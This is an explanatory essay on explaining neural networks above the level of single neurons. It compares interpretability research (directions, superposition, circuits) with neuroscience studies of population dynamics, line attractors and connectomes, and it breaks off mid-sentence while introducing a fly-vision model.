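# Explaining neural networks above the level of single neurons, and the comparison with neuroscience

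## What it means to explain a network above the level of its parts

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small connected units. Engineers decide how many units it has and which connect to which, but an automatic procedure called training sets the strengths of the connections. Training adjusts these strengths over a very large number of examples until the outputs are right. The finished network may recognise dogs in photographs or write computer code, but no one has written down the method it uses. Interpretability researchers try to work out that method by studying the network's internal workings.

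Neuroscientists have had much the same problem with brains for far longer. Researchers in both fields disagree about what an explanation should consist of. Some explanations describe single components, such as a nerve cell or a connection. Higher-level explanations account for behaviour in terms of larger or more abstract things, such as the joint activity of thousands of cells or a procedure they carry out together. The choice affects which experiments researchers run and what they accept as an answer.

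### Neurons, directions and the residual stream

A neuron in an artificial network outputs one number, its activation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (a connection strength fixed in training), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. The common function, ReLU, changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones as they are. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0, inputs of 3 and 2 give an activation of 6 − 2 = 4. Inputs of 1 and 5 give a total of 2 − 5 = −3, so the activation is 0. In a brain, a neuron is a nerve cell. Its firing rate roughly corresponds to the activation, and the synapses, the junctions between cells, roughly correspond to the weights.

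Information can sit across several neurons without being legible in any one of them. Suppose a network processes six sentences, and two of its neurons, A and B, have these activations:

| Sentence | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Medium question | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Long question | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Short statement | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Medium statement | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Long statement | 6 | 7 | −1 |

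Neuron A takes the same three values for questions as for statements, so its value alone can't be used to tell them apart. Neuron B is little better, since 3 and 5 appear in both groups and only the extreme values distinguish them. Both neurons mostly track sentence length. Subtracting B from A cancels out length and leaves a value that separates questions from statements perfectly. The pattern "+1 on A, −1 on B" is a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many activations. Its strength is measured by multiplying each activation by its entry in the pattern and adding the results. The property that the direction tracks, here whether the sentence is a question, is a feature. A single neuron is the special case of a direction with a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else.

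A researcher who did not know the pattern could find it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The probe would score just as well if every later part of this network ignored A and B. To test whether the network uses the information, the researcher has to intervene by changing the internal activity and watching the effect. Suppose the researcher takes the medium statement, where A is 4 and B is 5, and adds the direction once. A becomes 5, B becomes 4, and A − B changes from −1 to +1. If the network now treats the sentence as a question, the direction has some causal effect on its behavior.

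Language models have an additional structure called the residual stream. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the residual stream is a running list of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The list starts as a code for the token. Each layer takes its input from the list and adds its output to it, so at any depth the list is the sum of the original code and the outputs of all earlier layers. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

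The individual entries of that list are not special. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the whole residual stream were rotated, and every set of weights that touches it were rotated to match, the model would behave identically with entirely different numbers in it. There is therefore little point in asking what entry 212 means, and anyone who wants to describe the residual stream has to look for directions. Neurons are different because a function like ReLU acts on each one separately, so a single neuron might mean something by itself.

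### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision, sorted such questions into three levels, and his scheme is still standard in the brain sciences. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and the form of representation it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to a cash register.

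At the computational level, a cash register adds. Any working register should show 101 when given 89 and 12. At the algorithmic level, registers can add in different ways. A decimal register adds 9 and 2, writes 1 and carries 1, then adds 8, 1 and the carried 1 to get 10. A binary register adds 1011001 to 0001100 and gets 1100101, the binary form of 101. At the implementation level, the carrying may happen in brass gears or in transistors.

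A complete description at one level can leave the other levels unexplained. Somebody with a perfect drawing of every gear in an adding machine might not notice that it adds. Knowing only that the machine adds isn't enough to identify a fault that makes it get 89 + 12 wrong but 81 + 12 right, whereas knowing the algorithm makes this easy, because only the first sum needs a carry. The levels also constrain one another, since a proposed algorithm has to compute the right thing and the parts have to be capable of running it. He and colleagues use grammar as an example for language models. "The model completes sentences grammatically" is a computational claim, "it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, then picks the verb to match" is an algorithmic one, and "these neurons encode the number of the subject" is about implementation. They judged that most interpretability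 research had studied implementation, some had begun to study algorithms, and the computational level remained relatively neglected.

### What systems neuroscience tries to explain

Systems neuroscience studies how nerve cells work together to produce perception, memory and action. Researchers have to explain behaviour from partial recordings, because their instruments pick up a small sample of the cells in a region and very little of the wiring between them. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) treats explanation in the field as largely mechanistic. A mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts, their organisation and their activities, and shows how these produce the behaviour of interest. The description should be abstract, yet detailed enough to run as a model.

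An explanation at this level does not require a map of every synapse, and the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have argued that it should not. Nobody can think about the interactions of 100 trillion synapses at once, so a science that required this would have a goal no human can reach. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson accepts only part of this argument. A compact theory is easier to use, but compactness is not evidence of truth, and the correct account of some brain function may be complicated. Thompson prefers to treat intelligibility as one consideration in the search for a true explanation, and notes that theories that look unintelligible now may become intelligible as the tools improve.

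The explanation of how the eyes hold still is a small example of what the field looks for. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on the exchange of methods between neuroscience and machine learning, describes the accepted mechanism as a network of neurons that feed back onto one another and form a "line attractor", a continuous row of stable states, one for each eye position. Activity therefore stays wherever the last eye movement left it. This explanation identifies a group of cells, how they interact and a causal claim that an experimenter can test, without listing synapses.

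### Single neurons or populations

People can accept an explanation like that one and still disagree about whether the explanatory part is the particular cells and their connections or the row of stable states. David Barack and John Krakauer named the two positions. The Sherringtonian view, after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, takes the reflex as its model. A sensory neuron excites the neurons that drive one muscle and, through an intermediate neuron, silences those that drive the opposing muscle. Tracing these connections explains the reflex. On this view, thinking will turn out to have the same kind of explanation, though a much longer one.

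The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, a physicist who showed how networks of simple units can store memories as stable patterns of joint activity. Its unit of explanation is a population of many neurons studied together. If a researcher records 100 neurons, their activity at any moment is a point in a space with 100 axes, and the point moves as the animal perceives or decides. The view explains behaviour by the layout of that space and the movement within it. Recording only part of the population is less of a problem on this view, because the path should look much the same whichever of its cells are recorded.

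Both sides agree that brains consist of neurons, but they differ about the order of explanation. If a ball breaks a window, the ball's speed and hardness explain the break, and its molecules explain the hardness. For a Hopfieldian, neurons play the same role as the molecules. The two sides also disagree at more than one of Marr's levels, since each has its own kind of algorithm (signals passing between connected nodes, or movement through a space) and its own account of the biology.

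A property of a population of neurons can help to explain behaviour even though no single neuron has that property. In one experiment, monkeys saw two pictures in sequence and, after a delay, had either to recognise the sequence or to pick out its pictures in order. Researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex and estimated the dimensionality of the activity there, meaning the number of independent ways in which the population's activity varied. It was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. The difference disappeared when the analysis left out the neurons' non-linear responses to combinations of task conditions, which are the responses that make a single neuron hard to label. Lower dimensionality leaves fewer distinctions for the rest of the brain to use, which helps to explain the errors. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not reduce the dimensionality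 themselves to see whether mistakes followed.

Sherringtonians can point to many single cells with clear functions. The best known are grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Hopfieldians reply that the population solves the problem of tracking position and that grid cells emerge as a result, as they do in some artificial networks trained on that problem. This reply is reasonable, but almost any finding about a single cell could be explained in the same way. Similarly, a Sherringtonian can attribute almost any population effect to the underlying wiring, so neither type of finding will settle the dispute in general. Neuroscientists were still trying to bring the two sides together in 2023 at a workshop of the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, where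 both Barack and Krakauer spoke.

### The same choice in artificial networks

Interpretability began closer to Sherrington, with single neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed treating single neurons and even single weights as worth serious study, and spending thousands of hours tracing them. The team studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. They traced how the network builds these neurons from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers, and found that the weights leading into a curve detector are laid out in the shape of the curve. A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out one task in this way. The team then set the weights of a curve circuit by hand, based on their account of how it worked, and the copy behaved much like the original, which is strong evidence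 for a claim about a mechanism.

The same article reported the main obstacle, which is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings. The network also had a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next layer it spread the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely need to be told apart within the same patch of an image, so the same neurons can represent both.

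*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) turned the suggestion into a general hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them, and tested it on a network small enough to check. The network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, then computes a reconstruction of x as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of constants. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. In one case, the network had five features and only two numbers to store them in. When all the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually zero, it stored more of them, using other angles.

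Suppose a network represents five features as directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When feature 1 is fully on, it gives a reading of 1 on its own direction and a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. Adding a constant of −0.31 and then applying ReLU removes the false readings and leaves 0.69 of the true one, which is usable. But if features 1 and 3 are on together, they partly cancel. After the same step, both of their readings are zero, and feature 2, which is absent, has a reading of 0.31. Overlap therefore benefits a network only if such combinations are rare.

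The experiment proves that superposition can happen but does not measure how much of it there is in a large model, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. They did report that neurons with one clean meaning seemed rare in language models, and that impression moved much of the field away from studying single neurons. Some researchers looked for directions that correspond to traits such as honesty. Others trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long learned list. These directions are often easier to interpret than neurons, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that they are not the only way to decompose the activations. The list is therefore partly the researcher's choice, whereas neurons are part of the network. Evidence from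 late 2026 has also reopened the question of whether neurons are interpretable.

He and colleagues argue that even a perfect list of labelled parts would fall short, because the activity profiles of individual neurons are often not enough to show how a system computes. They borrow an example from the study of flocks, in which birds steer towards the average heading of their neighbours. Examining one bird in isolation won't reveal this rule. The example is a good one, but it shows only that parts need to be studied in relation to each other, which people who trace circuits also do. Each bird does follow the rule, and isolation hides it by removing the bird's neighbours.

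Kästner and Crook reach a similar conclusion in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, but they start by criticising the practice of explaining an AI system one decision at a time, for instance by marking which parts of an image most influenced its classification. They discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Highlighting the label as the influential region does not explain why the writing outweighs the fruit. Researchers traced the error to neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes it possible to predict the same error for other objects. Kästner and Crook want researchers to break a system into functions, locate the parts responsible and reconstruct how those parts work together, as biologists do. Their example of success is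 the curve circuit in InceptionV1. They argue for studying the parts as an organised whole, so their argument does not support explanations that ignore the parts.

The comparison with the brain is weakest on access. A neuroscientist works from a sample, while an interpretability researcher can read every weight and activation and repeat any experiment exactly. Kästner and Crook see this as a reason for optimism. Yet Thompson observes that people who know the precise mathematical function a network computes still feel there is more to know, so missing data cannot be the whole difficulty in neuroscience either. Full access also does not make every experiment practical. According to The Transmitter, a comprehensive account of a network's circuits can, in the worst case, require exponentially more interventions as the number of neurons grows. A network of just thirty neurons has more than a billion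 subsets of neurons that a researcher could silence.

### Three questions for any explanation

The methods of neural network research and neuroscience have become similar enough that the same questions apply to both. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the linear probe is essentially the same method as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which brain-imaging researchers were already using to read information from patterns of activity across many points in a scan. The limits on what a probe can establish about a language model therefore also apply to pattern analysis of a brain.

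1. What is the unit of explanation? It may be a neuron, a direction, a population, an algorithm or a shape in the space of activity. The evidence has to concern that unit. Finding neurons that respond to the number of a verb's subject, for example, does not yet show that the network follows the three-step grammatical procedure.

2. Did anyone show that the network uses the unit, or only that it is present? Decoding and correlation establish presence. Use requires an intervention, and even then the inference can go wrong: The Transmitter describes "localization illusions", in which an intervention ties a function to the wrong part of a network.

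3. What does the explanation leave out? An account may hold for one task and fail on the next, or cover only some of the inputs, or describe an algorithm without saying which parts run it. The gaps are usually large. *Understanding Large Language Models* finds that current explanations typically cover a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons.

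## A monkey's decision explained by the joint activity of many neurons

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps an animal respond to whatever matters for its current goal. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) explains a monkey's decision by describing how the joint activity of neurons in this region changes over time, without labelling individual neurons. This explanation is an influential application of the Hopfieldian view.

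### The task and the recordings

Two macaque monkeys watched a cloud of red and green dots for 750 milliseconds. Some of the dots moved together in one direction and the rest moved at random. The monkey had to report the direction of movement in the motion context and the more common colour in the colour context. It answered by looking at one of two targets. The shape and colour of the mark at which it had been looking showed which context applied. The experimenters varied the strength of the motion and of the colour independently, so the same dots could require opposite answers in the two contexts. Both monkeys learned to rely on the relevant feature and largely ignore the other.

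Many neuroscientists explained this ability by early selection, in which attention weakens the irrelevant signal in the sensory areas so that little of it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Mante and colleagues tested this by recording in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps select and produce eye movements. They collected 388 responses from single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit responses, in which an electrode picks up several neurons at once. They recorded most of these in separate sessions, so they averaged each response over trials of the same kind and pooled the averages into one population.

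The researchers treated the pooled activity as a point in a space with one axis per response, and kept the 12 directions in which the activity varied most. Within the space spanned by those 12, they found four perpendicular directions that tracked the upcoming choice, the motion evidence, the colour evidence and the context. These four signals were separate in the population's activity even though single neurons mixed them.

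During a trial the point drifted along the choice direction, one way for one target and the opposite way for the other, as expected if the population was adding up evidence. Motion also pushed the point along the motion direction, and colour pushed it along the colour direction. These pushes were only slightly weaker when the feature was irrelevant. Strong irrelevant motion pushed the point further than medium-strength relevant motion did, but had almost no effect on the monkey's choice. The irrelevant signal had clearly reached the prefrontal cortex, so early selection could not explain why the monkey ignored it.

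The population's motion direction and choice direction stayed almost the same in the two contexts, so a change in these directions can't explain why motion had little effect on the choice in the colour context. Any explanation had to show how the same push on the population's activity could affect the choice in one context but not in the other. The evidence against early selection is good for motion in both monkeys and for colour in monkey A. In monkey F, the response to colour looked much like the response to a choice, and Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject early selection for colour.

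### The mechanism in a trained network

To find a candidate mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, in which the units' activity at one moment feeds back to affect their activity at the next. Every unit received noisy motion and colour signals, along with a signal indicating the context. The researchers specified only the answer, +1 for one choice and −1 for the other, and training set the connection strengths. The trained network made choices much as the monkeys did, and its activity changed over time in much the same way. However, the motion and colour signals faded in the monkeys before the dots disappeared, while in the network they lasted as long as the input.

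The researchers then analyzed the network with a method that David Sussillo had developed with Omri Barak. The method searches for fixed points, states that the network stays in once its sensory input stops. Near a fixed point, a complicated network behaves almost like a simple linear system, which researchers can describe completely with mathematics.

In each context the fixed points formed a line attractor along the choice direction, like the one that holds the eyes still. Activity pushed off the line returned to it, and the activity's position along the line stored the running total of evidence. Each line had an especially stable point at either end, one for each choice.

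The line attractor explains how the network stores evidence, but the network also has to select which evidence to store. It does this as the activity returns to the line after a pulse of evidence, because the activity can also move along the line as it returns. The direction that determines how far it ends up moving along the line is called the selection vector, **s**. If the pulse pushes the activity by **i**, the lasting movement along the line is **s** · **i**, the sum of the products of their matching entries.

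A network with a state of only two numbers, x and y, is enough to show this. Let x be the position along the line and y the distance away from it. At every step y halves. In the motion context, x changes by the same amount as y in the opposite direction, so x + y stays constant. In the colour context, x changes by the same amount in the same direction, so x − y stays constant. Any state with y = 0 is a fixed point. A pulse of motion evidence adds 1 to x and 1 to y, and then the two contexts diverge:

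| Time after the motion pulse | Motion context (x, y) | Colour context (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| One step | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Two steps | (1.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Eventually | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

The motion pulse starts out identical in both contexts, but the network keeps it in the motion context and cancels it in the colour context. The selection vector is (1, 1) in the motion context, which gives 1 + 1 = 2, and (1, −1) in the colour context, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. If a pulse of colour evidence adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y, the result is 0 in the motion context and 2 in the colour context. The effects of pulses add up, so three motion pulses for one choice and one for the other leave x at 2 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 4 in the motion context, however many colour pulses arrive with them.

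In the real network, the connections are the same in every context, but the context signal moves the activity into a different part of the space. Because the units are non-linear, the same connections have different effects there, and the selection vector points in a different direction.

The line attractor and the selection vector are properties of the population, not of any single unit. There is strong evidence that they produce the network's decisions. The researchers placed the network at a fixed point, gave it a brief pulse and watched the activity settle as the account predicted. They did not intervene in the monkeys' brains, so for the prefrontal cortex the mechanism was a hypothesis that fitted the recordings. A single line is also an incomplete description of prefrontal activity during such decisions. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic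 encoding during decision-making*, found that the activity first moves in a straight line as evidence accumulates, then rotates.

### Why a small sample of neurons might be enough

The 1,402 responses in the monkey experiment are a tiny sample, because mammalian circuits that control complex behaviour contain roughly a million to a billion neurons. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) noted that the number of neurons researchers can record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, complete recordings would be more than a century away. They therefore developed a theory of when a sample accurately represents the whole circuit. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) developed the full theory and tested it on recordings from monkeys reaching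 for targets.

The theory starts from the fact that neural activity changes smoothly. A reach lasts about 600 milliseconds, and in one monkey the population needed about 126 milliseconds to change appreciably. One reach therefore leaves time for only about five clearly different patterns of activity, however many neurons take part. Gao and colleagues turned this into a quantity called neural task complexity, or NTC:

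NTC = C × (L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K) / (λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ_K)

K is the number of task parameters, such as the time since the reach began and its angle. L is the range that a parameter covers in the experiment, and λ is how far the parameter has to change before the activity looks appreciably different. C is a constant that the theory supplies. Gao and colleagues proved that

D ≤ min(M, NTC)

where M is the number of recorded neurons and D is the dimensionality of their activity, averaged over repeated trials. They measured D with the participation ratio, the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the separate patterns. It equals 5 when five patterns share the variance equally, and it is close to 1 when one pattern dominates.

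In the reaching experiment, K was 2. For monkey H, time ranged over 600 milliseconds with a λ of 126, angle ranged over 2π radians with a λ of 1.82, and C was 2/π. The complexity was therefore (2/π) × (600/126) × (6.28/1.82), or about 10.5. The dimensionality measured from 109 neurons was 7.1. For monkey G, the complexity was 8.6 and the dimensionality measured from 42 neurons was 4.6. If the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in a macaque's motor cortex would not raise the dimensionality above 10.5 for monkey H or 8.6 for monkey G. When the researchers discarded as many as two thirds of monkey H's recorded neurons, the dimensionality hardly changed.

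Knowing how many dimensions the activity has does not guarantee that its path through them has the right shape. For this, Gao and colleagues used the mathematics of random projections. Recording two neurons out of three is like looking at the shadow of a curve in three-dimensional space. If the curve runs at an angle to all three axes, its shadow has much the same shape whichever two neurons the researcher records. If the curve runs along the axis of one neuron, missing that neuron ruins the picture. For curves and surfaces at random angles, the number of neurons needed is

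M ≥ (K/ε²) × (c₁ log NTC + c₂ log N + c₃)

N is the total number of neurons in the region, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are fixed constants. The error ε is the largest fractional error in the distance between any two points on the path. Halving the error takes four times as many neurons. If doubling the number of task parameters also raises the complexity, it more than doubles the number of neurons needed.

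Brain size has little effect on how many neurons are needed because only its logarithm matters. A region with a billion neurons has a thousand times as many as one with a million, but the logarithm of that number is only 1.5 times as large. The 2015 article left this term out and concluded that circuit size does not matter, which is slightly too strong. The number needed also depends on the logarithm of task complexity, so a moderately harder task needs only moderately more neurons.

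Gao and colleagues used the theory to plan an experiment that nobody had yet done, in which a monkey reaches to any point on a sphere around its shoulder. The parameters are time and two angles. With values of λ taken from the flat reaches, the complexity is about 0.51 × 4.41 × 3.37 × 3.37, or 25. About 300 neurons should be enough to recover the path of activity with an error of at most 20%.

These numbers depend on the activity being spread over many neurons and on the unrecorded neurons being similar to the recorded ones. The second assumption may be false if a region contains several cell types or if its parts do different jobs. Gao and colleagues found that the motor cortex data behaved like a random projection. But they had to treat the 109 and 42 recorded neurons as the whole population and sample from those, so the test did not cover the much larger step from 109 neurons to 500 million.

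The theory also weakens a common argument for the population view, that low-dimensional activity is a sign that the brain computes in a simple way. In the reaching experiment, the simplicity of the task and the smoothness of the activity were enough to explain most of the low dimensionality. Laboratory tasks like the one with the dots are also simple, which may be a large part of why four directions give such a neat description.

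### Recordings with many dimensions

Larger recordings give reason to doubt that neural activity is generally low-dimensional. A talk abstract in World Wide's *Information Capacity* describes recordings from 20,000 neurons at once in awake, behaving mice. The activity was high-dimensional, and the variance of its patterns followed a power law. This means that the variance falls steadily from the strongest pattern to the weakest, with no point after which only noise remains.

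Under a power law, the number of dimensions can keep growing as researchers record more neurons. Suppose the strongest pattern has a variance of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, with as many patterns as recorded neurons. With 100 neurons, the strongest 36 patterns account for 80% of the variance. With 10,000 neurons, reaching 80% takes about 1,400 patterns. The participation ratio for the same data rises only from about 16 to 58. Some of the disagreement about whether brain activity has few or many dimensions therefore comes from how people count dimensions.

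Gao and colleagues' theory can accommodate these recordings. For a set of separate stimuli, such as unrelated pictures, the NTC is the number of stimuli, so an experiment with a thousand pictures allows up to a thousand dimensions. The group's results for reaching come from averages over many repetitions of one simple task, whereas a freely behaving mouse does many things that no experimenter controls. Defenders of the population view can also point out that a single variable can produce high-dimensional activity if the path the activity follows bends enough. The angle of a reach is one number, but if each neuron responds only to a narrow range of angles, the activity passes through a new dimension every few degrees.

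Under this defence, the few variables that matter can be hidden in activity with thousands of dimensions, so a researcher can no longer find them just by looking for the directions with the most variance. In another talk on World Wide, the speaker distinguished a weak principle, that reducing the number of dimensions is a convenient way to make sense of data, from a strong one, that it brings researchers closer to how circuits compute, and argued that innocent-looking choices in the analysis can make either appear true. The monkey study relies on the strong principle, since it treats the line attractor as part of the mechanism.

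### Different mechanisms behind the same activity

Even a perfect description of the activity may not reveal the mechanism that produces it. In 2024, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two circuits that keep a running total of their input (*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*). One was a line attractor. The other was a chain that holds a signal by passing it from one pattern of activity to the next, so the memory lasts only until the signal reaches the end of the chain. The researchers recorded 5% of the simulated neurons in each circuit and fitted a model with five internal variables to the recordings.

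The models reproduced both recordings very well, and both contained a line attractor. Researchers sometimes score line attractors by dividing the decay time of the slowest pattern by that of the second-slowest and taking the base-2 logarithm, and they accept scores above 1. Both models scored above 6, so the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. The chain has no such slow pattern. A long chain needs many neurons, and a model with five variables can reproduce its long memory only if one variable decays very slowly.

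In this comparison, the model recovered a real line attractor from 5% of the neurons, but it also found a line attractor when the real circuit was a chain. Finding one in a fitted model is therefore weak evidence that the brain has one. Qian and colleagues also showed that partial recordings of non-linear networks can lead to false fixed points and false cycles. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that very sparse samples can give large errors in the recovered dynamics even when the researcher knows the true equations. This result does not contradict Gao and colleagues, whose bound concerns the shape of an averaged path, not the forces that produce it.

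Mante and colleagues did not make this mistake, because they trained their network on the task and not on recordings. But they risked a related one, because training might find only one of several mechanisms that fit the data. Pagan, Tang and colleagues, including Mante and Sussillo, showed in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024) that this had happened.

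They trained rats on a version of the task with sound. For 1.3 seconds a rat heard clicks of high or low pitch from the left or right, and it had to judge either the side with more clicks or the more common pitch. As in the monkeys, irrelevant evidence reached the frontal cortex. The researchers then asked how any network with a line attractor could respond more to evidence when it is relevant. The lasting effect of a pulse is **s** · **i**, so the network has to change **s**, **i** or both. A change in **i** can lie along the line attractor or at right angles to it, which gives three basic mechanisms. All three can give the result from the two-number example:

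| What changes between contexts | **s**, relevant / irrelevant | **i**, relevant / irrelevant | Immediate movement along the line | Lasting movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | (1, 1) / (1, −1) | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Input, at right angles to the line | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | (1, 1) / (1, −1) | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Input, along the line | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | (1, 1) / (−1, 1) | 1 / −1 | 2 / 0 |

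If the selection vector changes, the switch has to be in the region that makes the decision, but if the input changes, the switch could be in a sensory area or on the route from there to the decision region. Mante and colleagues concluded that the selection vector changes, but they could not have detected a change in the input to their network with the mathematical approximation they used.

When Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and analysed them with an approximation that could detect it, most still relied mainly on the selection vector. But the team also built networks by hand with any mixture of the three mechanisms, and all of them produced averaged paths like those recorded from monkeys and rats. Among other published models of the task, one depends entirely on changes in the input at right angles to the line, and another changes its input and its selection vector equally.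 The evidence that had seemed to favour one mechanism came partly from the training procedure's tendency to produce networks that use it.

The monkey recordings do not settle the question either. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models directly to prefrontal responses. A model whose internal dynamics changed with the context performed as well as one with fixed dynamics, in which small changes in the input produced the context-dependent responses.

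### How defenders of the population view respond

Pagan and colleagues consider their results compatible with the population view, since all three of their mechanisms use a line attractor. When context changes the input along the line, relevant and irrelevant clicks have different effects immediately. With the other two mechanisms, the difference takes time to develop, so a click just before the decision should matter about as much in either context. The theory therefore made the new prediction that how quickly the difference appears in a rat's neurons should indicate how the rat weighs early and late clicks.

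The researchers measured the neural effect with clicks from the first half of each trial and the behavioural effect with clicks from the second half. Across seven rats and both features of the sound, the two effects correlated at −0.73, in the direction the theory predicted. The rats also differed widely, although all performed well. The correlation would be hard to explain if the line attractor were only a by-product of the analysis. But it does not identify the mechanism in any one rat, because a changing selection vector and a change in the input at right angles to the line both act slowly.

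More information about the circuit can narrow the possible explanations. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models fitted to a simulated zebrafish whose true circuit the researchers knew. An unconstrained model missed most of the influence of one group of neurons on another and included feedback within the second group that did not exist. A model that was also given a list of which connections existed, but not their strengths, recovered the sign and pattern of the real influence. Proponents of the population view can use such information, but they must then accept that activity alone was insufficient, which is part of the Sherringtonian case for complete wiring diagrams.

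Defenders and critics agree most about intervention. Qian and colleagues recommend disturbing the activity directly to check whether a supposed attractor is real. Silencing a whole region isn't precise enough to test this. Pagan and colleagues silenced the frontal orienting fields on both sides of the brain and showed that rats need them for the task, but the rats would need them whatever mechanism operates there.

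An experiment on movement planning in mice is an example of a more informative test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes how neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain hold a plan while the mouse waits to move. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the population's activity moved away from its usual path and then quickly returned to it. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Each side could therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other. The return to the path is expected if the activity follows an attractor, and researchers had to intervene on particular parts of the brain to learn where the restoring force came from.

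## The worm and the fly: what a complete wiring diagram explains

Researchers can read every connection in an artificial neural network. The closest biological counterpart is a small animal for which they have a complete wiring map, called a connectome.

### Measured signals in the worm

The nematode worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Its wiring diagram dates from 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that every worm has the same neurons, with largely the same connections, and suggests that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

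Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how far the wiring predicts the flow of signals. They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with a focused beam of light and used a fluorescent protein to see which other neurons responded. Pooling results from 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons (66% of the possible pairs in the head). In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

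They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram. They set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, estimated from gene activity whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and let signals travel along every route. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But the simulation's R² was below 0, which means it predicted the sizes of the responses less accurately than giving every pair the average response would have. Many pairs with a direct connection reliably showed no response.

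One reason is that a wiring diagram doesn't reliably show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. When the researchers fitted strengths and signs to their measurements, the agreement improved but was still poor. Another reason is that neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing molecules called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded to it. In the simulation, three types of neuron should not have responded, but they responded strongly in ordinary worms, and weakly or not at all in mutants with a defect in this kind of release. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way, and these signals were about as fast as other signals.

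Some of the mismatch could come from the simulation, which relied on assumptions about timing and other properties. But the direct connections without responses and the responses to RID don't depend on the simulation. The worms' condition is also a concern, because the researchers held them still and the genetic changes needed for the experiment had made them sluggish. When free, they moved at 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms.

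The measured map predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, and modellers have begun to check their models against it. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, for example, compares the map with a simulation of a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. But the map is a table of 23,433 effects, which describes the parts without explaining how a worm decides to turn round.

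### A working model of fly vision

The fruit fly has far more neurons than the worm, but models built from its wiring have had more success. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The voltage V of each neuron follows

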